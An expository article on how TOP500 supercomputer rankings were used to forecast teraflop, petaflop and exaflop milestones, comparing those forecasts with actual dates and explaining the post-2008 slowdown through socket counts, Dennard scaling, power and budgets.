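# TOP500 forecasts of exascale and zettascale computing, and how they turned out

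## How the TOP500 list turns past results into forecasts

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by their speed on a single test. Hans Werner Meuer and Erich Strohmaier launched the list at the University of Mannheim in 1993, together with Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, who had introduced the test. Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later became the fourth editor. A new edition comes out every June and November.

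The list gives speeds in flops, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is roughly an addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A gigaflop is a billion operations per second, and each of the next units (teraflop, petaflop, exaflop, zettaflop) is a thousand times larger than the one before. The fastest machine on the June 1993 list ran at about 60 gigaflops. The fastest on the November 2026 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026), about 37 million times faster.

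For the list's first fifteen years, speeds grew by a nearly constant factor each year, and the editors extended the growth curves to forecast when machines would reach the next milestone. The forecasts did well up to the first petaflop system in 2008. The editors then used the same method to forecast the first exaflop system for November 2018, which was about three and a half years too early.

### What the list records

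The TOP500 project grew out of a yearly count of vector computers (machines that apply one instruction to a whole array of numbers). From 1986 to 1992, Meuer reported how many were running in the United States, Japan and Europe. The last count came to 530. Meuer and Gietl (2012) recount in *Supercomputers* that by then massively parallel machines and powerful workstations had entered the market, and the gap in speed between the smallest and largest systems was so wide that a simple count meant little.

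The editors decided to rank machines by performance instead, and to accept only measured results. Manufacturers' estimates were "unsubstantiated and often outlandish", according to Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, and some were for machines that did not exist. The editors chose the Linpack benchmark partly for convenience, because it had far more published results than any other. The main alternative, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, could have ranked at most 40 percent of the systems. Linpack started as an appendix to a 1979 software manual, where its purpose, according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, was to give users a feeling for how long their matrix problems would take.

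The benchmark times the solution of a large system of linear equations, A x = b, where the matrix A is dense (nearly all its entries are nonzero) and random. The score is the number of operations the standard algorithm needs, about ⅔n³ for n equations, divided by the running time. The operations are calculated from this formula rather than counted during the run. With a million equations the formula gives about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, so a machine that finishes in 667 seconds scores one petaflop. Operators may choose n to suit their machine, and the best speed they achieve, called Rmax, determines the rank. The list also gives Rpeak, the theoretical maximum speed of the hardware.

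Because the operation count comes from a formula, an algorithm that did less work would get credit for operations it never performed. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore require LU factorization with partial pivoting, done in 64-bit (double-precision) arithmetic. They exclude fast matrix multiplication such as Strassen's method, solutions computed in lower precision and then refined, and software that imitates floating-point arithmetic with integers. These rules keep scores from 1993 and 2026 comparable, but they also exclude all progress in algorithms from the curves.

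Critics have long objected that Linpack overstates machines' performance because it makes light demands on memory. The editors tested how much this matters by comparing the No. 1 systems with winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for real scientific applications. The applications averaged about half the Linpack speed of the top machine, but their speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, against 1.89 for the No. 1 systems. The choice of benchmark therefore seems to affect the measured speed much more than its growth rate. The editors also report a correlation of 0.99 between the two series, but this is weaker evidence than the similar growth rates, because any two series that grow exponentially will correlate strongly.

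### From a curve to a date

The editors started the list to describe the market at a given moment, but soon found the long series more valuable than any single edition, partly because the systems on the list changed so quickly. In the 1990s, about 160 systems dropped off every six months, and a machine at position 100 would be gone within two or three years, so each edition mostly reflected recent hardware.

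The projections usually use three curves: the performance of the fastest system (No. 1), the 500th system (the entry level) and all 500 combined (the aggregate). In June 2026 the entry level was 2.66 petaflops and the aggregate was 18.73 exaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The No. 1 curve rises in steps because a record machine tends to stay on top for several editions, while the entry level rises much more smoothly.

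Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (1999), in *The marketplace of high-performance computing*, describe the method as "linear regression on the logarithmic scale". Something that grows by a constant factor each year becomes a straight line when one plots its logarithm against time. So the procedure is to take the logarithm of each result and find the line that fits best:

log₁₀ R(t) = a + bt

Here R is performance, t is time in years, and b is the slope. The growth factor, the number by which performance is multiplied in one year, is g = 10ᵇ. The time needed to get from the current level to some target is then:

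years = ln(target / current) / ln g

The 1999 paper lists the entry level for all thirteen editions from June 1993 (0.422 gigaflops) to June 1999 (24.73 gigaflops), which is enough data to try this. A least-squares fit to those values gives b = 0.302, or g = 2.01. All thirteen values are within about 16 percent of the line, even though most of the manufacturers in the market were going out of business. Extended forward, the line reaches one teraflop in August 2004. The entry level was 850 gigaflops in November 2004 and 1,166 in June 2005, so the line was early by one edition.

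The forecasts depend on the editors' stated assumption that current developments "will continue for some time to come". The regression includes no information about chips, budgets or electricity, so it cannot predict a slowdown in growth.

The dates are also sensitive to g, especially for distant targets. BlueGene/L, the IBM machine that led the November 2007 list, ran at 478.2 teraflops, and an exaflop is 2,091 times that speed. If performance doubles every year, the formula gives 11.0 years, or November 2018. With g = 1.9 it gives 11.9 years, and with g = 1.8 it gives 13.0, or November 2020. All three growth factors were defensible given the data at the time. For the petaflop, which was only about twice BlueGene/L's speed, the same three factors give dates within ten weeks of one another.

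The starting point also matters, at least for the No. 1 curve. Japan's Earth Simulator led every list from June 2002 to June 2004 with 35.86 teraflops. At g = 1.8, a forecast based on that score would have predicted a petaflop in early 2008 if made in June 2002, but in early 2010 if made in June 2004. Fitting a line through all the editions smooths out flat stretches like this one, which is a good reason to use the regression rather than the latest record alone.

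### What the growth consisted of

In the 1999 fits, the performance of the entry level, the 500th system, doubled every year, while the other curves grew by a factor of 1.8 ± 0.07 a year. These rates could not both last, because the 500th system would gain on the first by a factor of 2/1.8 each year and overtake it in about 42 years, which is impossible by definition. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) repeated the analysis with twelve years of data and found growth rates that were closer together, at 1.9 for the entry level and 1.8 ± 0.05 for the rest.

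Both rates are well above Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, which the editors expressed as a growth factor of 1.58. To find out where the extra growth came from, they divided the aggregate performance by the total number of processors on the list. They left out SIMD systems, whose huge numbers of very weak processors would have distorted the average. In the 1999 paper, the number of processors grew by a factor of 1.30 a year and the speed of the average processor by 1.40. Multiplying these gives the aggregate's growth factor of 1.82.

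Supercomputers sped up faster than chips did because each generation of machines contained more chips, and this part of the growth faltered after 2008. The speed of the average processor was growing more slowly than Moore's law. The editors had not expected this, and suggested that ordinary microprocessors were lowering the average as they replaced powerful vector processors. They predicted that the average would grow at the full Moore's law rate once the mix settled. It was still not doing so in 2005, when the number of processors was growing by a factor of 1.29 a year and their average speed by 1.40, and the editors offered the same explanation again.

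### How the early forecasts turned out

Meuer made the earliest of these forecasts at the 1997 International Supercomputing Conference, and the trade publication HPCwire later quoted his recollection of it. The editors published others in the 1999 and 2005 papers; in a SIAM News article by Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues, *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing*; and in Strohmaier and Meuer's 2003 review, *Supercomputing*. Meuer discussed the petaflop again in 2008, shortly before a machine reached it.

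| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast | First list to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system above 1 teraflop | Meuer, 1997 | 2005 | June 2005 |
| Every system above 1 teraflop | Strohmaier and colleagues, 1999 | by 2005 | June 2005 |
| First 100-teraflop system | Strohmaier and colleagues, 1999 | by 2005 | June 2005 |
| First petaflop system | Strohmaier and colleagues, 1999 | around 2009 | June 2008 |
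| First petaflop system | Dongarra and colleagues | about 2010 | June 2008 |
| First petaflop system | Strohmaier and Meuer, 2003 | towards 2010 | June 2008 |
| First petaflop system | Strohmaier and colleagues, 2005 | about 2009 | June 2008 |
| First petaflop system | Meuer, 2008 | November 2008 | June 2008 |

In 1997, Meuer told a room of experts that in eight years even the 500th system on the list would pass a teraflop, and admitted to not feeling "too comfortable" about saying so. The forecast was less reckless than it sounded. Only one machine on the June 1997 list had passed a teraflop, Intel's ASCI Red at 1,068 gigaflops, and the runner-up reached only 368 (Meuer 2008, *The TOP500 Project*). But the entry level, the speed of the 500th system, was 7.68 gigaflops and had to grow by a factor of 1.84 a year, and over the previous four years it had grown by 2.07 a year. At that pace it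 would have passed a teraflop in early 2004. Growth slowed a little, and the entry level passed a teraflop on the first of the two lists in 2005.

The US government's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which bought supercomputers to simulate the ageing of nuclear weapons, planned to have a 100-teraflop system by April 2003. The editors' trend line reached 100 teraflops in 2005. BlueGene/L was the first system to pass that mark on Linpack, with 136.8 teraflops in June 2005, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005). The trend line had the right year, but comparing it with the ASCI plans is not quite fair because, as Dongarra and colleagues point out, those plans referred to peak speed, which is easier to reach than the same figure on Linpack.

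The petaflop came sooner than most of the forecasts predicted. IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached 1.026 petaflops in June 2008 (TOP500, 2008). Starting from ASCI Red's 2.1 teraflops in June 1999, growth by a factor of 1.8 a year would have reached a petaflop in December 2009. The No. 1 score actually grew by a factor of 1.99 a year over those nine years, partly because it rises in steps and ASCI Red had already been on top for two years in 1999. Still, an error of a year or so over nine years is good for technology forecasting. Meuer's own forecast from 2008 deserves less credit because IBM was already building Roadrunner, with completion scheduled for that year.

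TOP500 calls the list "an exceptionally reliable tool for forecasting developments in performance". The record up to 2008 supports a more modest claim, because it consists of three milestones within three years, all forecast from the same data. The two milestones for the No. 1 system also depended on one customer, because BlueGene/L and Roadrunner both went to US nuclear weapons laboratories, as ASCI Red had. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effects of a regularity in the technology from those of a steady procurement programme.

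The editors did not try to forecast what the machines would look like, writing in 1999 and again in 2005 that no reasonable projection was possible for the architecture of a petaflop system. The machines on the list changed enough between those years to justify their caution. In November 1999 the list included seven clusters, systems assembled from many standard computers joined by a network. Five years later it included 294. Systems with Intel processors went from 6 to 318 between November 2000 and November 2004. Yet the growth factor of the aggregate barely changed, from 1.82 in the first paper to 1.80 in the second. Roadrunner was a further departure, a hybrid that paired ordinary AMD Opteron processors with Cell chips to speed up the arithmetic. The list published seven months before Roadrunner had only one machine that mixed processor types in this way, at No. 16.

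## The exaflop forecasts and what happened

The editors began to forecast machines beyond the petaflop years before any system reached one petaflop. In 2005 Strohmaier and colleagues speculated that, if performance kept doubling every year, the first system above 100 petaflops would arrive "around or shortly after 2015". In his 2008 retrospective on the list's first fifteen years, Meuer expected the entry level to reach a petaflop in June 2016 and the first exaflop system to appear in November 2018, according to HPCwire. Another summary of the paper, Oil IT Journal's *TOP500 founder looks back at high performance computing (HPC)*, gives 2015 for the entry level, so the June 2016 date is uncertain.

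Both forecasts assumed that the speed of the fastest system would grow faster than the factor of about 1.8 a year that the editors had measured. BlueGene/L led the November 2004 list with 70.7 teraflops. Starting from that speed, doubling every year gives 100 petaflops in spring 2015, while growth by a factor of 1.8 a year gives spring 2017. For the exaflop forecast, Oil IT Journal reports that the speed of the No. 1 system doubled every 14 months, which is a factor of 1.81 a year. At that rate, starting from BlueGene/L's speed in 2007, the top system would reach an exaflop in autumn 2020. Reaching it in November 2018 would require doubling every year.

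In October 2008, Meuer presented a simpler argument to an audience of industrial customers. The Cray-2 had reached a gigaflop in 1986, ASCI Red a teraflop in 1997 and Roadrunner a petaflop in June 2008. These steps were 11 years apart, so Meuer marked the next one "2019 ??" on a slide, and added the name of Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who keeps running past the edge of a cliff. Gietl and Meuer (2009) repeated the 11-year rule in *The Top Trends in High Performance Computing*. They thought a 100-petaflop system would most likely arrive in 2016, and wrote that exascale systems would "hopefully" follow in 2019.

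A thousandfold gain in 11 years is a growth factor of 1.87 a year, close to what the regressions gave. The rule alone is weak evidence because it rests on only two intervals. Gietl and Meuer also saw that growth might slow, because a straightforward extrapolation put an exaflop system's power consumption at hundreds of megawatts.

Three years later, Meuer and Gietl fitted a line to all 39 lists up to June 2012 and again forecast an exaflop by 2019, with only petaflop systems on the list in 2016. Their fit showed the speed of the No. 1 system doubling every 13.2 months. In November 2012 the new No. 1, Titan at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 17.6 petaflops, close to the 16.4 petaflops given by the 11-year rule counted from Roadrunner.

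### Official targets

Governments and their laboratories also set target dates for exascale. Unlike trend forecasts, these were plans that their makers could spend money to meet. *Horst Simon* (Bashor, 2014), written for a US Department of Energy computing centre, gave 2020 as the goal for the first systems. A slide from Russian Supercomputing Days (2021) gave later targets of 2021 for China and 2021 to 2022 for the United States.

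The United States set an exascale goal partly for the sake of presentation. Simon, who helped organise the first planning meetings in 2006, recalls that the scientists were worried about power, programming and new architectures, and did not want to call the project "exascale". The head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science thought Congress would find a number easier to understand and support, and the initiative became a race to reach a fixed speed.

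Forecasts based on plans are more accurate once someone has ordered the machine. Gietl and Meuer wrote in 2009 that Sequoia, which IBM was developing for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would run in 2012 and lead the list, and it took first place that June. The American exascale target of 2021 to 2022 was also met, but the earlier goal of 2020, which Bashor stated six years ahead, was missed.

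### Simon's bet

Simon, one of the list's editors, did not believe the forecasts, and in 2010 he bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, $1,000 that there would be no exascale machine by 2019, the widely expected date at the time. Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future* reports that Lippert was confident enough to double the stake when they met again at a conference in Hamburg in June 2011. Simon gave the terms two years later in TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*. Lippert would win if a system with an Rmax above one exaflop led the list by November 2019, and the loser would pay $2,000 or €2,000. Simon expected to win but said he would rather lose, because that would mean the machine existed.

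Simon objected mainly to straight-line extrapolation, which he called "wrong" because the industry faced a change of technology, with three competing processor designs and no clear winner. He put the most efficient systems at one to two megawatts per petaflop, so an exaflop machine would need one to two gigawatts, which was unaffordable. He also expected that moving data would use more energy than computing with it, and that a single Linpack run would occupy an exascale machine for five or six days. In 2011 he had already doubted the funding, saying "Everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it." Lippert pointed to three European projects that had just received money.

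Simon won easily. *Are Supercomputers Going to Reach the Exaflop per Second Barrier Soon?* (Getov, 2020) reported that Summit, an IBM system at Oak Ridge, led the November 2019 list with 148.6 petaflops, about 15 percent of an exaflop. Lippert's centre did not have an exaflop machine until November 2025.

Simon was right about the date but too pessimistic about power. He described the recent improvement in efficiency as a one-time gain from new types of processor. Yet Sequoia already needed only about half a megawatt per petaflop in 2012, and Frontier, the first machine on the list to reach an exaflop, now needs about 0.018 megawatts per petaflop, roughly 27 times less.

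In the same interview Simon offered to bet that by 2015 all of the top ten systems would use accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that take over most of the arithmetic from the ordinary processors. He would have lost, because Sequoia and Japan's K computer, which have no accelerators, ranked third and fourth in November 2015. Two of the top ten systems in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) still have none, Japan's Fugaku and the No. 1, LineShine. David Kirk, the chief scientist of the GPU maker Nvidia, made a similar mistake in 2008 when he predicted that three of the top five systems would have GPUs by 2012. In June 2012 only one did. Given these errors, the editors' refusal to forecast architectures looks sensible.

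### How far off the forecasts were

Summit was the first system to pass 100 petaflops. It entered the list in June 2018 with 122.3 petaflops, according to Strohmaier (2018), in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*. China's Sunway TaihuLight had come close two years earlier with 93.0 petaflops, and if it had been 8 percent faster, Gietl and Meuer's date of 2016 would have been correct. The entry level reached a petaflop in June 2019, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *As supercomputers grow faster, Top500 hits 1.5 exaflops for the first time* (2019). Frontier, at Oak Ridge, followed in June 2022 with 1.102 exaflops, the first exaflop result on the list according to *What is an exaflop?*

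Forecasters were still extrapolating from the TOP500's exponential growth shortly before Frontier arrived. In April 2019, KTH, a Swedish technical university, used that growth to suggest that a supercomputer would reach an exaflop around 2021 (KTH, 2019).

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast | First list to show it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100-petaflop system | Strohmaier and colleagues, 2005 | around or shortly after 2015 | June 2018 | 2 to 3 years |
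| First 100-petaflop system | Gietl and Meuer, 2009 | 2016 | June 2018 | about 2 years |
| Every system at 1 petaflop or more | Meuer, 2008 | June 2016 | June 2019 | 3 years |
| Every system at 1 petaflop or more | Meuer and Gietl, 2012 | 2016 | June 2019 | about 3 years |
| First exaflop system | Meuer, 2008 | November 2018 | June 2022 | 3 years 7 months |
| First exaflop system | Gietl and Meuer, 2009 | 2019 | June 2022 | about 3 years |
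| First exaflop system | Meuer and Gietl, 2012 | by 2019 | June 2022 | about 3 years |
| First exaflop system | KTH, 2019 | around 2021 | June 2022 | about 1 year |

All eight forecasts gave dates that were too early. Their errors are not independent, because the forecasts extend the same few curves and Meuer was involved in most of them. But before 2008, forecasts for the fastest system had tended to give dates that were too late.

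In the fourteen years from Roadrunner to Frontier, the top speed grew by a factor of 1,074, or 1.65 times a year. The editors' fits had implied growth of 1.8 to 1.9 times a year. At the slower rate, a thousandfold gain takes nearly 14 years instead of 11.

Most of the shortfall came after 2013. From Roadrunner to the Chinese system Tianhe-2, which led the November 2013 list with 33.9 petaflops, the top speed grew by a factor of 1.91 a year, slightly faster than the 11-year rule requires. From Tianhe-2 to Frontier, it grew by a factor of only 1.50 a year. When Simon criticized the straight-line forecast in May 2013, the top speed was still following it.

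Growth slowed earlier at the entry level. It stood at 60.8 teraflops in June 2012 and took seven more years to reach a petaflop, growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year, compared with the 1.9 that Meuer and Gietl had fitted. In 2015 Strohmaier and colleagues dated this slowdown to 2008. It had little effect on the 2012 projection because a line fitted to all the lists since 1993 averages four slow years with fifteen fast ones.

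Slower growth accounts for only about half of the error in Meuer's 2008 forecast of the exaflop date, and the rest comes from the growth rate used to calculate it. With the 14-month doubling time, the forecast would have been autumn 2020, and Frontier would have been less than two years late.

### Whether the date depends on the definition

Frontier may not have been the first machine to run Linpack at an exaflop. Reports in 2021 said two Chinese systems, Tianhe-3 and a successor to TaihuLight, had done so, but neither has an exaflop result on the list. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) still credited China with several exascale-class systems and noted that it no longer took part in the ranking.

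If one of these machines did pass an exaflop during 2021, Meuer's November 2018 forecast was two to three years early instead of three and a half. Performance since Roadrunner would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, still below the fitted rates. Simon would have won the bet anyway. The missing results affect the reliability of the curve more than they affect these findings, because the list can only show the fastest system that someone chooses to submit.

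Counting lower-precision arithmetic changes the date much more. In 2018 a genomics program on Summit passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, using shorter numbers than the 64-bit ones Linpack requires. In 2020 Fugaku passed an exaflop on HPL-AI, a benchmark that solves a dense system of equations in low precision and then refines the answer, a method the TOP500 rules forbid. Russian Supercomputing Days lists a score of over 2 exaflops for Fugaku on this test. Fugaku's score on ordinary Linpack is 0.442 exaflops.

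By this standard the exaflop arrived in 2018, as Meuer had forecast. The match is a coincidence, though, because the editors fitted their line to 64-bit results, and only another 64-bit result can test it. Frontier runs 8.4 times faster on HPL-MxP, the current name of HPL-AI, than on Linpack, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The list's leaders, improving by a factor of 1.65 a year, needed more than four years to speed up that much. The ratio between the two benchmarks ranges from 3.6 for LineShine to 24.4 for SoftBank's CHIE-4, so no single factor converts one kind of exaflop into the other.

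Frontier was the first exaflop system on the list by theoretical peak speed as well as by Rmax. Fugaku, which led the list before Frontier, has a peak of only 0.537 exaflops. The 1.5 exaflops in SiliconANGLE's 2019 headline was the combined speed of all 500 systems, the fastest of which ran at less than a tenth of that.

The exaflop is still well in the future if measured by HPCG, a stricter companion benchmark introduced in 2014 that depends much more on how fast a machine can fetch data from memory. Getov found that the leading systems scored nearly a hundred times lower on HPCG than on Linpack, with no sign that the gap was closing. The best HPCG score in 2026 is 22 petaflops, about 2% of an exaflop.

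### The exascale systems of 2026

Five systems on the November 2026 list have an exaflop result. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) confirms that their order has not changed since June, when Fortune (2026) described them as the world's only publicly verified exascale computers.

| System | Site | First list with an exaflop result | Linpack speed (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) |
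|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre, Shenzhen, China | June 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | November 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | June 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | June 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | November 2025 | 1.000 | 15.8 |

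LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026. It is the first Chinese system to lead since TaihuLight in 2017, and TOP500 (2026) notes that China has reported no other big system. The Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center built it from Chinese processors with 304 cores each, for a total of 13.8 million cores. It reaches about 80 percent of its theoretical peak on Linpack. The other four machines all use GPUs or similar accelerators.

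Exascale systems have spread more slowly than petaflop systems did. In June 2012, four years after Roadrunner, the list had 20 systems at a petaflop or more, and the fastest ran at 16 times Roadrunner's original speed. In June 2026, four years after Frontier, the list had five exascale systems, and LineShine was twice as fast as Frontier was at its debut.

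## Why growth fell below the trend line

In 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues identified when performance growth on the list had slowed and what accounted for the slowdown. Until 2008, the performance of the fastest system, the 500th system and the average system all grew by a factor of about 1.91 a year. After 2008, the 500th system's performance grew by a factor of only 1.55 a year, slightly less than Moore's law, which they put at 1.59. The average, which is the aggregate divided by 500, kept growing at the earlier rate until 2013 and then slowed similarly.

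Performance that grows by a factor of 1.91 a year increases about 1,200-fold in 11 years, compared with about 120-fold at a factor of 1.55 a year.

### Machines stopped getting bigger

The editors again split growth into the number of processors and the speed of each, but this time they counted each socket as one processor, however many cores (separate processing units) it held. They used only the new systems on each list and left out vector and accelerated machines as well as SIMD ones.

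| Growth factor per year | Up to 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sockets per new system | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Linpack speed per socket | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Measured growth of the entry level | 1.91 | 1.55 |

The speed of each socket kept growing at the same rate, but the number of sockets in a new system grew more slowly. That number had been doubling every 2.7 years, and after 2008 it was on course to double only every ten years. On a logarithmic scale, this change accounts for about nine tenths of the slowdown at the entry level.

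The exact match after 2008 is partly luck, because the product describes the average new system, while the measured rate describes the slowest system on the list. The sample also leaves out accelerated machines, which were a minority in 2015 but made up 58 percent of the list by November 2026. The decomposition explains the 2008 break well, but it explains little about the GPU machines that now hold most of the top places.

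The constant 1.45 is also evidence against the editors' earlier view that the decline of vector machines was holding the average down. The 2015 sample contained no vector machines, yet speed per socket was still growing more slowly than Moore's law.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Strohmaier offered a physical cause at a conference in June 2019, according to the trade publication The Next Platform (2019). He blamed the end of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

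P = C V² f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k, the capacitance and the voltage both fall by k, and the frequency can rise by k. The power of each transistor then falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit on the same area, the chip as a whole uses no more power than before, even though it has more transistors and runs them faster.

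Dennard scaling stopped working between about 2005 and 2007. Transistors had become so small that leaking current overheated the chips, and manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size. At a fixed voltage and frequency, a chip with k² times as many transistors uses k times as much power. If the frequency also rises by a factor of k, the chip uses k² times as much. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for more cores. In the editors' data, the speed per core stagnated in the late 2000s while the number of cores per socket rose.

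Strohmaier attributed the five-year gap between the bends in the two curves to buyers' behaviour. Systems near the bottom of the list tend to belong to companies, which watch price and performance closely. When new processors disappointed them, they kept their old machines or bought smaller ones, and growth in entry-level performance slowed at once. Government laboratories, which dominate the aggregate, have fairly stable yearly budgets. They could save for an extra year or two and then buy a proportionally larger machine, which hid the slowdown in the aggregate until 2013. The Next Platform adds that many large systems adopted GPUs in those years, which would have given them a one-time performance boost.

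This explanation does not fit easily with the 2015 decomposition. If new processors had disappointed buyers, speed per socket should have grown more slowly, but it did not. A company that judged processors by their Linpack scores would have had no reason to hold back from buying in 2008.

The two accounts agree if buyers cared about something other than Linpack. Doubling the clock speed doubles the speed of almost any program, but doubling the number of cores helps only as far as a program can divide its work among them. Most commercial software divides its work less well than Linpack does, so a new processor may have sped up companies' programs much less than it sped up Linpack. This is plausible, but Strohmaier's argument, as reported, included no measurements of commercial software to confirm it.

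Electricity may be another link. Even under ideal Dennard scaling, a chip of a given size used the same power in every generation, so a machine's power grew about as fast as its number of sockets. At 1.29 times a year, that comes to a factor of about 46 over the fifteen years to 2008. Such growth would have hit a limit eventually, and the end of Dennard scaling brought the limit closer by making it harder to speed up a socket without raising its power.

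But a limit on power cannot directly explain the break at the entry level, because the machines there are small. The 500th system in November 2026 ran at 2.857 petaflops. Even with a tenth of Frontier's efficiency, it would need only about half a megawatt, which an ordinary data centre can supply. The price of the machine is more likely to limit its owner. Strohmaier's charts of power efficiency don't help to date the change either, because they begin in 2008.

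### The power limit on the largest machines

Power matters much more at the top of the list. In 2008 a study led by Peter Kogge for DARPA, the US military's research agency, examined whether an exaflop machine would be possible by 2015. The group treated 20 megawatts as the most that a large computing centre could reasonably supply. Its most aggressive design, using the silicon technology it expected by 2015, still needed about 67 megawatts. Twenty megawatts became the usual limit that exascale projects aimed for. To stay within it, an exaflop machine must achieve 50 gigaflops per watt, more than a hundred times Roadrunner's efficiency.

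The table compares systems that led the list with that goal. The first three rows use figures from Strohmaier's 2018 slides. The rest use data from the June 2026 list (Martin Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), which include later, faster runs by Fugaku, Frontier and El Capitan.

| System | First list as No. 1 | Linpack speed (petaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt | Megawatts per exaflop |
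|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | November 2012 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 466 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 93.0 | 15.4 | 6.0 | 166 |
| Summit | June 2018 | 122.3 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 72 |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | 442 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 68 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1,353 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 18 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | 1,809 | 29.7 | 60.9 | 16 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2,198 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 19 |

In 2018, the year of Meuer's forecast, an exaflop machine with Summit's efficiency would have used about 72 megawatts. The DARPA group's estimate of 67 megawatts was therefore about right, but the technology arrived a few years later than the group had assumed. Frontier was the first machine to lead the list with an efficiency above 50 gigaflops per watt, and also the first to lead it with an exaflop. This is good evidence that efficiency affected when exascale computing arrived.

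Cost also limited growth. Summit used less than half of the 20 megawatts, and a larger version using all 20 would have reached about 280 petaflops, but Oak Ridge did not buy one. The US Department of Energy had set aside $325 million for Summit and its sister machine Sierra together. An exaflop machine was technically possible in 2018, but it would have taken more than eight Summits and cost well over a billion dollars. Frontier cost about $600 million, less than half as much, and used about a third of the power.

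Some systems also exceeded the 20-megawatt limit. Aurora uses nearly twice that much for barely more than one exaflop. LineShine stays within 20 megawatts per exaflop but uses 42.2 megawatts in total. It is 1.62 times as fast as Frontier and uses 1.72 times as much power, so its entire lead comes from using more power. HPC7, at the Italian energy company Eni, is the most efficient of the top ten systems that report their power, but it is only about 19 percent more efficient than Frontier.

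### The recession, budgets and Aurora

The entry level began to fall behind a little early for the recession that started in late 2007 to be the cause, though some observers blamed it. The Next Platform dates the first small miss to the June 2008 list, which came out three months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and buyers had ordered most of the machines on that list even earlier.

The shape of the curve is stronger evidence against this explanation. The entry level kept growing at the slower rate long after the economy recovered. If the recession had only delayed purchases by two years, the entry level would have fallen two years behind and then grown as fast as before. The aggregate slowed in 2013, years after the recession ended. The recession may have made the 2008 break sharper, but it cannot explain why growth stayed slow.

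Budgets in general are harder to rule out. In another article on the June 2019 list, The Next Platform describes growth as "limited as much by budgets as by technology" and argues that making a supercomputer more powerful is much easier than lowering the cost of each calculation. The two causes are hard to separate, because when the price of computing falls more slowly, growth slows even if budgets stay the same. A record of what each system cost would help. Users have asked the list's editors for one, but the editors say that cost data are difficult to define and collect consistently.

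Aurora is the best-known case of a single project going wrong. In 2015 the Department of Energy ordered it from Intel for delivery in 2018, with a peak speed of 180 petaflops. Intel cancelled the processor Aurora was designed around, and in 2017 the department changed the plan to an exascale machine due in 2021. Manufacturing problems at Intel then delayed the GPUs for the new design, and Aurora did not pass an exaflop on Linpack until June 2024.

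Aurora's delays had little effect on the growth rate. The original Aurora would have had a lower peak speed than Summit, which arrived in the year Aurora was due. If the redesigned machine had passed an exaflop on the November 2021 list, it would have beaten Frontier by seven months, and the top speed since Roadrunner would have grown by a factor of 1.67 a year instead of 1.65. The delays also don't explain the slowdown at the entry level of the list, which began earlier. They came partly from the growing difficulty of making smaller transistors, which also contributed to the wider slowdown.

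### How the revised forecast did

Strohmaier and colleagues also lowered their forecast because of the slowdown, writing in 2015 that the performance of the largest systems would probably grow about 100-fold over the next decade, instead of the historical 1,000-fold. They warned that growth would slow further once Moore's law weakened.

In November 2015 the fastest system was still Tianhe-2, at 33.9 petaflops. Ten years later it was El Capitan, at 1,809 petaflops according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Performance had grown by a factor of 53, or 1.49 a year. The revised forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.9, roughly a year and a half of growth at the actual rate. The old rule would have been too high by a factor of about 19.

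How accurate the forecast looks depends on the dates chosen. Starting in November 2015 makes growth look faster, because Tianhe-2 had already led the list for more than two years and its successor, TaihuLight, was nearly three times as fast. From TaihuLight in November 2016 to LineShine in November 2026, the top speed grew only 24-fold. The editors were right that growth would be far below the historical rate, but it was even slower than they predicted.

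Starting from Roadrunner's speed in June 2008, the same two growth factors give an exaflop in early 2019 (at 1.91 a year) and early 2024 (at 1.55 a year). Frontier arrived between those dates, somewhat closer to the later one, as one would expect if the top of the list kept to the old rate for a few years after 2008. Switching to the slower rate only in November 2013, from Tianhe-2's speed, gives an exaflop in summer 2021, less than a year before Frontier. The editors could have made that calculation in 2015, and it would have been closer than any of their forecasts of 2018 or 2019.

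### The slowdown up to November 2026

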